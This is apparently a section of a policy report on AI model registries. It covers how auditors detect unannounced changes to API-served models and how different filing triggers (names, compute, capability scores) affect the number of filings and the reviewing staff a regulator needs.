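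A hash shows that the file has changed but not whether the change matters. One more step of training changes the hash as completely as switching to a new model does, and so does saving the same weights in another file format or at lower precision. But giving the model a new system prompt or a web browser can change what it does without changing the hash of the weights. A registry could ask for separate hashes of the weights, the system prompt and the settings, which would at least show which part had changed. Customers can't calculate any of these hashes, because an API sends them only the model's answers.

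Customers see a model name, but the model behind it can change. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of how fairness audits go out of date, gives two recent examples. From October 8, 2026, requests for gemini-3.7-flash went to a different model. Nothing in the responses showed this, although Google had disclosed the switch in a changelog. Anthropic's claude-fable-5-1 also changed, but its responses still carried the same name. The name alone can't show whether Anthropic altered the weights, the safeguards or the software that runs the model.

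Published test results aren't enough to find unfiled changes either. *Silent Updates* (2026) covers nine AI providers and concludes that outsiders generally could not verify that a company was serving the model it had evaluated.

### Comparing a service with a reference

A single answer says little about which model produced it, because models usually choose each token partly at random. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare whole collections of answers. Their test works as follows:

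1. The auditor sends the same prompts, several times each, to the service and to a trusted copy of the model.
2. For each prompt, the auditor measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions where they match.
3. The auditor calculates the average similarity within each collection (S₁ and S₂) and between the two collections (S₁₂).
4. The auditor repeats the calculation with two collections that both come from the trusted copy, to see how large a difference chance alone produces.

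The distance between the two models is:

D = S₁ + S₂ − 2 × S₁₂

If answers match at 30% of positions within the first collection, 34% within the second and 27% between them, D is 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.27 = 0.10. Identical models would give a D near zero. The auditor concludes that the models differ if chance would rarely produce a D as large as that observed.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt, for a total of 250 answers from each of the two models being compared. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models they had quantised or watermarked. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps. The test detected the change in one model fine-tuned on computer code even when the prompts came from Wikipedia. This is useful for a regulator, who often won't know which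 skill a developer has been working on.

In summer 2024 they tested 31 endpoints, addresses where a company serves a particular model through its API. Nine companies ran these endpoints and claimed that each served one of four Llama models whose weights Meta had published. Eleven endpoints gave significantly different answers from Meta's weights. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each test cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but he and his colleagues report that they did not share the work with any tested company before publishing it.

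These results show that hosting companies often serve something different from the published model. They are not evidence that developers secretly update their own models. The test also needs a reference, and nobody outside the company has the weights of a closed model. A registry could instead collect a few hundred answers on the day an entry opens and compare later answers with them. This would show whether the service had changed since that day, but not whether the first answers came from the version in the filing.

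A large distance also does not mean a large change in ability. In a coding test, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

An earlier study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), caused a public controversy over the difference between changed answers and changed ability. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The researchers asked each version whether certain numbers were prime and told it to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Some headlines asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber, but Zou told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was improving or declining.

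In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. The first version of the study tested the models only on prime numbers. When they added 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", so both were mostly guessing. In the coding test, the June version did worse partly because it added text around its code, and the study had not checked whether the code itself was correct.

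The figures of 84.0% and 51.1% come from a revised version of the study that includes composite numbers, so the drop remained even with the criticism taken into account. The choice of composites probably explains much of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites in a range, many of which are even or end in 5, and the March version could identify those as composite. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any number with a factor below 30. The June version had also mostly stopped showing its reasoning, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about 4. A different prompt might have recovered some of the lost accuracy. The study is therefore good evidence that GPT-4's behaviour changed, but only weak evidence that it became less able.

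It is also not an example of catching an unannounced change, because OpenAI itself offered the March and June versions as separate snapshots.

### Cheaper tests since 2025

To catch an unannounced change, a regulator would have to test services continuously. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, estimate that sampling one endpoint every hour would cost $146 a year with Gao and colleagues' method and $0.14 with their own. Their method uses the log probabilities that some APIs return with the answer, which show how strongly a model favours each possible next token. They send the letter "x", ask for one token back, and check whether the average log probabilities have shifted. In experiments, this detected a single step of fine-tuning.

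Researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, and none affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When the researchers asked providers about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details. A regulator with the power to demand answers would have learned more.

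Providers can also block this method. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many AI services, returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting one-token requests sent to its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter.

The group's next method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only text. The researchers search for short inputs where two possible next tokens are almost tied, and set the temperature, which controls randomness, to its minimum. At that setting the model picks the most likely token nearly every time, so a small change to the weights usually has no visible effect. But if two tokens are tied, the same change can make the model pick one of them every time. The researchers followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms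 one of them, where the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a model twice the size. The other seven have no direct confirmation.

A provider that recognises test questions could answer them with the old model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), Zhu, Ye and colleagues reduce this risk by avoiding recognisable patterns of questions, but their test needs an authentic copy of the model for comparison. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) also considers providers that switch models for only some randomly chosen requests. Passing a test is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applies Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial resellers, warns that a pass covers only the prompts in the test.

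### Alarms with harmless causes

The more sensitive a test is, the more often it reacts to changes that don't need a registry entry. A provider may spread requests across machines with different chips (load balancing), and the number of requests a machine handles at once can affect how it rounds numbers. Either can change which token a model produces. Quantisation can too, but it can also make a model noticeably worse.

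Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) saw such causes in practice, as they report in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*. In December 2025, their system sent an alarm about an endpoint run by Parasail, and the company confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. A month earlier, nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint for the model Kimi K2 had set off an alarm, while the endpoint run by Kimi's own developer had set off none.

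Infrastructure faults can also make a model's answers worse. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure did this to Claude for weeks before anyone identified them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Registry staff might want to know about such a fault, but triggers based on training would not require a filing.

Frequent testing produces many false alarms even when the error rate is low. If a regulator tests 100 endpoints every day and each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will get about 365 false alarms a year. Suppose each model also changes once a year, which is close to the rate of suspected changes in the 2025 study, and the test catches every change. Then 100 of the 465 alarms will be real. If a tenth of those changes needed a filing, about 2% of all alarms would lead to one.

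Researchers have several ways to reduce the number of false alarms. The 2025 study by Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only when the measurement was at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's recent average. Leshin and colleagues combine evidence from repeated checks before declaring a change. *API-TAIL* (2026), by researchers at the company TokenRhythm Technologies, runs the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings and raises an alarm only if the endpoint's answers look unusual for all of them. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints.

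That tolerance can hide updates. In simulations where 10% of answers came from another model, API-TAIL usually detected the substitution with 200 requests. But with ordinary user settings, it almost never detected answers from the previous release of the same Qwen model, served by its developer, even when they made up a quarter of the total. A complete replacement might be easier to detect, but this is still a serious weakness because a registry most needs to notice new releases of the same model. The method also requires the model's weights.

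A registry should probably respond to an alarm by asking the developer about it and, if the answer is unconvincing, rerunning capability tests. It should not treat an alarm as proof that a filing is missing.

### What only inspection can show

Outsiders can't test a model that only a company's staff or approved customers can use. Outside tests also can't measure how much compute a change used or show whether two products came from the same pre-training run. Officials need the company's own records in these cases.

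| Record | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| Training logs | Which weights the developer started from and what training it added |
| Compute records | Whether the added training passed a limit |
| List of internal versions | Which unreleased models exist and who uses them |
| Deployment logs | Which version served which customers, and when |
| Test results | What the developer knew when it decided not to file |

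*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that a company's records link each approved version to where and when it was deployed. The records should also show whether a release was a pilot or reached everyone, and who had the power to reverse it. With these records, an inspector could identify which users received the flattering GPT-4o update during OpenAI's A/B test, when most outside testers would still have been using the old version.

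A company writes its own logs, so it could leave things out. If it filed hashes when it created each version, any later rewriting of the logs would be easier to detect. In principle, cryptography could prove which model produced each answer without revealing the weights. But Chauvin and colleagues note that such proofs took several minutes to generate for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is far too slow for a chatbot.

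### Powers and penalties

The EU has the strongest inspection powers of the three jurisdictions in the table.

| | EU | California | New York (from January 1, 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces | European Commission | Attorney General | Attorney General; the state's AI office for disclosure statements |
| Means of checking | Can demand documents, information and access to the model | SB 53 creates no routine inspections | The office can add reporting duties by rule |
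| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The European Commission alone enforces the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. If a developer's documents don't settle a question, the Commission can evaluate the model itself through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. It can fine a developer that fails to notify, refuses access or gives misleading information. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

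New York's AI office can separately fine a developer $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, for failing to file a disclosure statement or to correct false information in one. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the act gives private parties no right to sue, so a customer who discovered an unreported change would have to persuade the state to take action.

A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue could face an EU fine of up to $600 million, while California's maximum for one violation is about $1 million. The penalties in both states apply to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that failed to publish a report would apparently not face them.

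California may rely more on employees than on technical tests. SB 53 protects staff who work on serious safety risks from retaliation if they report a violation to the Attorney General. These employees can know about a changed model before release and may know why the company decided not to report it.

That reasoning matters because showing that a model changed isn't enough to prove a violation. In California and New York, officials would have to show that the new version was "substantially modified", probably under the developer's own published test. In the EU, an update by the original developer doesn't create a new entry, so the Commission would have to show that the developer had neglected a continuing duty, such as keeping its risk assessment current. Outside evidence of a change could justify an investigation in any of the three jurisdictions, but the case would depend on the developer's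 internal records.

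## The number of filings under each trigger

The same series of models can produce very different numbers of filings, depending on the trigger. A regulator can estimate the yearly total with a simple formula:

F = N × (E + A + P)

The regulator receives N × (E + A + P) filings a year, where N is the number of developers in scope and E, A and P are the new entries, amendments and periodic reports that an average developer files in a year. If five developers each open four entries, make ten amendments and send two reports, the regulator receives 5 × (4 + 10 + 2) = 80 filings.

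Each trigger affects different terms. A compute threshold largely determines N, because a company with no model above it has nothing to file. It also adds one entry to E for each model that crosses it. A rule based on names or launch dates adds an entry to E every time the company releases something. A capability rule divides new versions between E and A according to how far each has moved from the baseline. The EU's lifecycle rule puts nearly all of a developer's later work under A. New York's disclosure statement adds half a filing per developer per year to P.

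### Ten OpenAI models

OpenAI's recent models show how far the counts can differ. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale of general ability. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve that converts an index value into an expected score, so the index can compare models even after some tests become too easy. No regulator uses the index, and it is only an example here of the kind of score a capability rule would need.

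Between August 2025 and September 2026, ten OpenAI models set records on the index. The first nine scores in the table come from Epoch AI's July 2026 edition. The tenth comes from a later edition, as reported in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The last column applies a rule that requires a new entry when a model scores at least four points above the last version with a full filing.

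| Model | Released | Score | Rise over previous version | Rise over last filed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 150.0 | | First entry |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 7 | 150.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11 | 153.8 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 11 | 154.7 | 0.9 | 4.7, new entry |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 5, 2026 | 155.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 5 | 156.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
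| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5 | 157.9 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23 | 158.6 | 0.7 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 23 | 161.3 | 2.7 | 6.6, new entry |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | 166 | 4.7 | 4.7, new entry |

If every product name gets an entry, there are ten entries. If every release date gets one, there are seven, because OpenAI launched two models together on three occasions. The four-point rule gives four entries if each version is compared with the last filed version. It gives two if each is compared with the version immediately before it, because only GPT-6 Astra gained four points that way.

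The count of two also depends on the order in which OpenAI lists models launched together. If it listed the Pro model first in each pair, GPT-5.2 Pro would follow GPT-5 Pro and score 4.2 points higher, so it would need an entry. GPT-5.5 Pro would follow GPT-5.4 and need one too. The total would double to four, although the models and their scores would be the same. With the last filed version as the baseline, reversing the pairs doesn't change the total, which is another good reason to prefer that baseline.

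OpenAI has not disclosed which of these models share a pre-training run, so a count of runs has to rely on assumptions:

- **Low scenario: two entries.** All nine GPT-5 models come from one run and GPT-6 Astra comes from another.
- **High scenario: six entries.** Each version number (5, 5.2, 5.3, 5.4, 5.5 and 6) has its own run, which the Pro model shares.

All ten could even come from a single pre-training run. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* mentions "big bets across pre-training", which suggests that at least this model had a new run. The assumption about Pro models follows OpenAI's practice with o3 and o3-pro.

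The compute rules are even harder for outsiders to apply. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, but labels this figure speculative. If it is right, GPT-5 is above the EU's threshold and below California's. Epoch's table has no estimates for the later GPT-5 models, so outsiders cannot use it to work out whether any of them used more than a third of GPT-5's compute in further training.

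### Scores that move without the model

Epoch AI recalculates the index as new test results arrive, which can change the score of an unchanged model. In the July edition, GPT-5.5 Pro led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0. In a later edition, which uses data from September 1, Fable 5 leads by 162.5 to 161.7.

These shifts are large enough to change the count. Lee gives GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI released in July 2026, a score of 162, compared with 161.1 in the September 1 data. If GPT-5.5 Pro also gained about a point between those editions, GPT-6 Astra was less than four points ahead of it, and the fourth entry drops out of the count. A registry could avoid this by scoring the old and new versions in the same edition, but developers would need to know, before releasing a model, which edition applied.

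Measurement error is also about as large as the threshold. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro in the September data runs from 159.0 to 164.9. Two models' scores probably share some of their error because many of the benchmarks are the same, so the difference between the models may be more reliable than either score. Even so, a regulator would have trouble defending a rule that requires no entry for GPT-5.5 at 3.9 points but would require one at 4.0.

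A single score can also hide differences between fields. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by two points overall but trailed it by three in software engineering. A rule based on the software score could therefore require new entries for different models than a rule based on the overall score.

### Changing the threshold

The table shows how the count for the ten models changes with the threshold. Every version that does not need a new entry counts as an amendment.

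| Rise that requires an entry | Entries, last filed version as baseline | Amendments | Entries, previous version as baseline | Amendments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 points | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 points | 5 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 points | 4 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 points | 3 | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 points | 2 | 8 | 1 | 9 |

As the threshold rises, the number of entries falls slowly if each version is compared with the last filed version, and much faster if it is compared with the previous version. With the previous version as the baseline and a threshold of six points, even GPT-6 Astra is an amendment to the GPT-5 entry, despite a total rise of 16 points from GPT-5.

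A small change to the threshold can also change which models get entries without changing how many do. Lowering the threshold from four points to 3.7 still produces four entries, but GPT-5.2 replaces GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro replaces GPT-5.5 Pro. Two regulators using these two thresholds could therefore report the same total but have full test results for different models.

When a rule compares each new version with the last one filed, each new entry raises the baseline by at least the threshold, T. If the score of a developer's best model rises by R points over a period, the number of new entries after the first cannot exceed R ÷ T, no matter how many versions the developer releases. For the ten models, R is 16 and T is 4, so there could have been at most four new entries after GPT-5, and there were three.

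Epoch finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a four-point rule would require at most three or four new entries a year from a developer that stayed at the frontier. A regulator could plan for this, which it can't do under a rule based on names. The limit holds only if the rule counts gains but not losses and the registry treats the developer's models as a single line. The limit would rise if AI progress sped up.

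### How amendments outgrow entries

The ten models are among 19 named OpenAI models released on 11 dates from GPT-5 onward, according to Epoch's September data with GPT-6 Astra added. The other nine set no records and include GPT-5.1, small models such as GPT-5 nano, and the three versions of GPT-5.6.

A four-point rule that counts only gains still gives four entries for all 19, since none of the other nine scored far enough above the last filed version. If the rule also counted losses, the small models would need their own entries. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 143.6 in May 2026, about 15 points below GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released 12 days earlier. It seems odd to call this a loss of ability, since OpenAI was offering a different product and had not made GPT-5.5 worse.

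Neither list includes updates that kept the old name. Suppose OpenAI had also updated its models once a month, or once a week, over the same thirteen months without renaming them.

| Versions counted | Entries | Amendments | Amendments per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten record-setting models | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| All 19 named models | 4 | 15 | 3.8 |
| All 19, and one unnamed update a month | 4 | 28 | 7 |
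| All 19, and one unnamed update a week | 4 | 71 | 17.8 |

Some of the unnamed updates might raise the score enough to bring an entry forward, but the total could not exceed five, whereas amendments have no such limit. The monthly and weekly rates are assumptions, but plausible ones, since the Future Society's article *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* mentions "hundreds of updates" to the leading developers' models in 2024.

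A capability rule therefore doesn't reduce the number of filings much by itself. If five developers each released 19 named models in a year and sent two periodic reports, a rule based on names would produce 5 × (19 + 2) = 105 filings. The four-point rule would replace 15 of each developer's 19 new entries with amendments, so the total would still be 5 × (4 + 15 + 2) = 105. The rule saves time because an amendment takes less time to review than the entry it replaces.

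Suppose a reviewer needs 20 working days for an entry, one for an amendment and three for a periodic report. The 20 days match the minimum that the EU's Code of Practice suggests for most of a developer's own tests, and the other two figures are guesses. Reviewing a year's filings would then take 1,930 working days under the name rule and 505 under the four-point rule. If each reviewer works 220 days a year, the regulator would need about nine reviewers under the name rule and between two and three under the four-point rule.

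Weekly unnamed updates would raise the second figure to 785 days, which is still manageable. But if each amendment took five days to review instead of one, the total would be 2,205 days, more than under the name rule. A regulator that wants to treat most changes as amendments therefore has to keep the amendments short or read only a sample of them.

If developers report periodically on every listed model, P depends on how many entries are still open, including those from earlier years. A developer that opens ten entries a year and closes none has 30 after three years, so twice-yearly reports on each would produce 60 filings a year. If each report covered all of the developer's models, it would file only two a year. The EU's six-monthly updates fall somewhere in between, because they apply only to models among the developer's most capable.

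### Forecasts for the whole field

The number of developers and models in scope is also growing. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will exceed legislators' thresholds. They project the world's total compute for AI, then estimate how developers will divide it among models of different sizes.

Their forecast has four main steps:

1. Total compute for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is an average of two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, with three times as much weight on the lower one.
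2. Developers use 40% of it to train models they release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, experiments and other uses.
3. The largest model each year takes a share of the training compute that varies from one simulation to the next, mostly between 5% and 50%.
4. Smaller models divide the rest as they did from 2017 to 2023, when models ten times as large received roughly ten times as much compute in total.

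Kumar and Manning ran the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives the median result for each year, followed in brackets by the range that contains 90% of the simulations. The first two columns of results are running totals, and the last counts only models released that year.

| Year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP by year end | Above 10²⁶ FLOP by year end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
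| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The filing formula uses the number of new models per year, which is roughly each year's total minus the previous year's. Based on the medians, about 32 new models would meet the EU's threshold in 2026 and 48 in 2028. About 17 and 34 would meet the threshold in California and New York in those years.

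If developers had to send two reports a year on every listed model, the EU's share of the formula would grow even faster, because the number of reports depends on the running total of listed models. On the median forecast, there would be 154 reports a year at the end of 2026 and 330 two years later. These figures are too high because they assume that no developer retires a model, but they show why a registry needs a rule for closing entries.

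The forecast deserves moderate confidence. Its ranges contain the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, which Kumar and Manning regard as considerable evidence for it. However, they fitted the simulation to data from 2017 to 2023, so this check mostly reuses the same data. They also predicted 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2024, and Epoch had found 24. That is a better test, although they had set the size of 2024's largest model to its known value.

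The forecast could be too high or too low for a particular law. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU would not regulate a model available only in China, and may not count image generators as general-purpose models. But they use a database of notable models, which omits some obscure ones, so their medians are probably too low. They also exclude models that other companies have modified. Most importantly for a registry, they count each released model once and do not forecast amendments.

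### A threshold that moves with the largest model

The last column of the forecast is nearly flat because the threshold rises with the size of the largest model. In Kumar and Manning's example, a regulator identifies the largest existing model at the start of a three-month period. Any model trained during that period must then meet the reporting rules if it is at least a tenth of that model's size.

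If the largest model was trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A new model trained with as much compute as GPT-5 would just qualify. Once another company trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10²⁶ FLOP, and a new model with GPT-5's training compute would no longer qualify.

A regulator with a fixed budget might like this stability. It could also choose a narrower band, within about a factor of three of the largest model, which would cover a median of only six to eight models a year, or a wider one, which would cover 20 to 24. Kumar and Manning caution that the right choice depends on whether danger comes from a model's absolute size or from its size compared with the frontier. Like the reported "state-of-the-art" test in the US framework, a moving threshold drops models that are no less dangerous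 than before, just as more companies can afford to train them.

A moving threshold is also harder to apply than a fixed one, because a company needs to know its competitors' compute as well as its own. The regulator would have to collect those figures and publish the resulting threshold each quarter, which would reveal the approximate size of the largest model.

### Newer counts

Epoch's 2025 count of about 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP is hard to update because developers have become more secretive. Epoch's July 2026 table has no compute estimates for Claude Opus 4, later Opus models, or OpenAI's models after GPT-5.

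Named releases are easier to count. Epoch's September data include 58 models released between January 1 and August 13, 2026. Of these, 32 came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, or about one a week. At that pace, the five companies would release 52 models a year, and a rule based on names would give each company an average of about ten entries. This count includes small models that may be below any legal threshold and leaves out models Epoch hasn't scored.

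If all five companies advanced at the frontier's pace, a four-point capability rule would produce at most 17 or 18 new entries a year. That is about a third as many as under the name rule, but the remaining releases would still need amendments.

### What reviewers can handle

Little public information exists on how many models a government can examine properly. The best figure comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). The government set up the center in 2023 under another name, so it had at least two years and four months to complete them.

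To assess every named release from the five American developers, CAISI would therefore have to examine more models in one year than it did in its first two years. It may have sped up since it began, but SecureWorld doesn't break the total down by year. CAISI also tests models hands-on, sometimes using versions with reduced safeguards. A registry office could process an ordinary filing far more quickly by checking the developer's own results.

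CAISI's capacity is less secure than the total suggests. Developers take part voluntarily. SecureWorld notes that the center has no permanent legal standing and that one director lost the post after four days. A mandatory registry could not depend on arrangements that a company or a new administration might end at any time.

The EU has more people, but few of them may be available for this work. In May 2024, the European Commission announced plans for more than 140 staff in five units at its AI Office. One unit deals with regulation and compliance, another with AI safety, and the others with research, innovation and beneficial uses of AI. The office also has duties beyond frontier models. The plan does not show how many employees could read a Model Report critically, which matters more than the total.

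If 32 new models a year exceed 10²⁵ FLOP and each initial filing takes 20 working days to review, the office would need about three full-time reviewers for these filings. At 48 models, it would need between four and five reviewers. Even a small unit could manage this. Amendments and periodic reports could easily require more staff than the initial filings, and a serious investigation could occupy the whole team for months.

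Kumar and Manning suggest two responses to growing numbers. Governments can hire more reviewers and ask less of developers whose models pose little risk, or they can exclude some models. A registry could combine these approaches by accepting a short notice for every version and fully reviewing only large changes. The notices would still need a format that software can sort, since nobody would have time to read hundreds of them closely.

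### The triggers compared

A low count can mean that a trigger has missed relevant models. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra but abandoned the rollout over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. A release rule would not require an entry for that model, although officials might well want to know about it. A compute rule would require one only if the model had its own pre-training run or enough added training to cross a limit.

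Capability rules don't cover changes in price. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. If a later update kept the same score and cut the cost by another two-thirds, a capability rule would require no new entry, even though three times as many people could afford the same dangerous help.

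The table shows the result of applying each trigger to the ten OpenAI models. A version counts as an amendment if the rule places it under an existing entry and the registry requires a filing for it.

| Trigger | Entries | Amendments | When officials hear | Changes it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New product name | 10 | 0 | At release | Retraining under an old name; models kept inside the company |
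| Release date | 7 | 0 | At release | Differences between models launched together; models kept inside the company |
| Pre-training run above 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 (low scenario) or 6 (high scenario) | 8 or 4 | Often before training begins | Gains from later training and tools, if amendments are not required |
| Added training above a third of the original compute | Unknown | Unknown | When the developer plans or completes the training | Large gains from a little training; new tools; distilled models |
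| Four-point rise over the last filed version | 4 | 6 | After testing, usually before release | Narrow dangerous skills; changes in behaviour; lower prices |
| Four-point rise over the previous version | 2 | 8 | After testing, usually before release | The same changes, and slow growth over many updates |
| Material change to the risk assessment, as in the EU's Code | 2 or 6, as for pre-training runs | Depends on the developer's judgement | Before release for planned changes; later for incidents | Changes the developer wrongly considers minor |
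| Company listing with periodic reports | 1, for the company | 0 | On fixed dates | Changes to individual models between reports |
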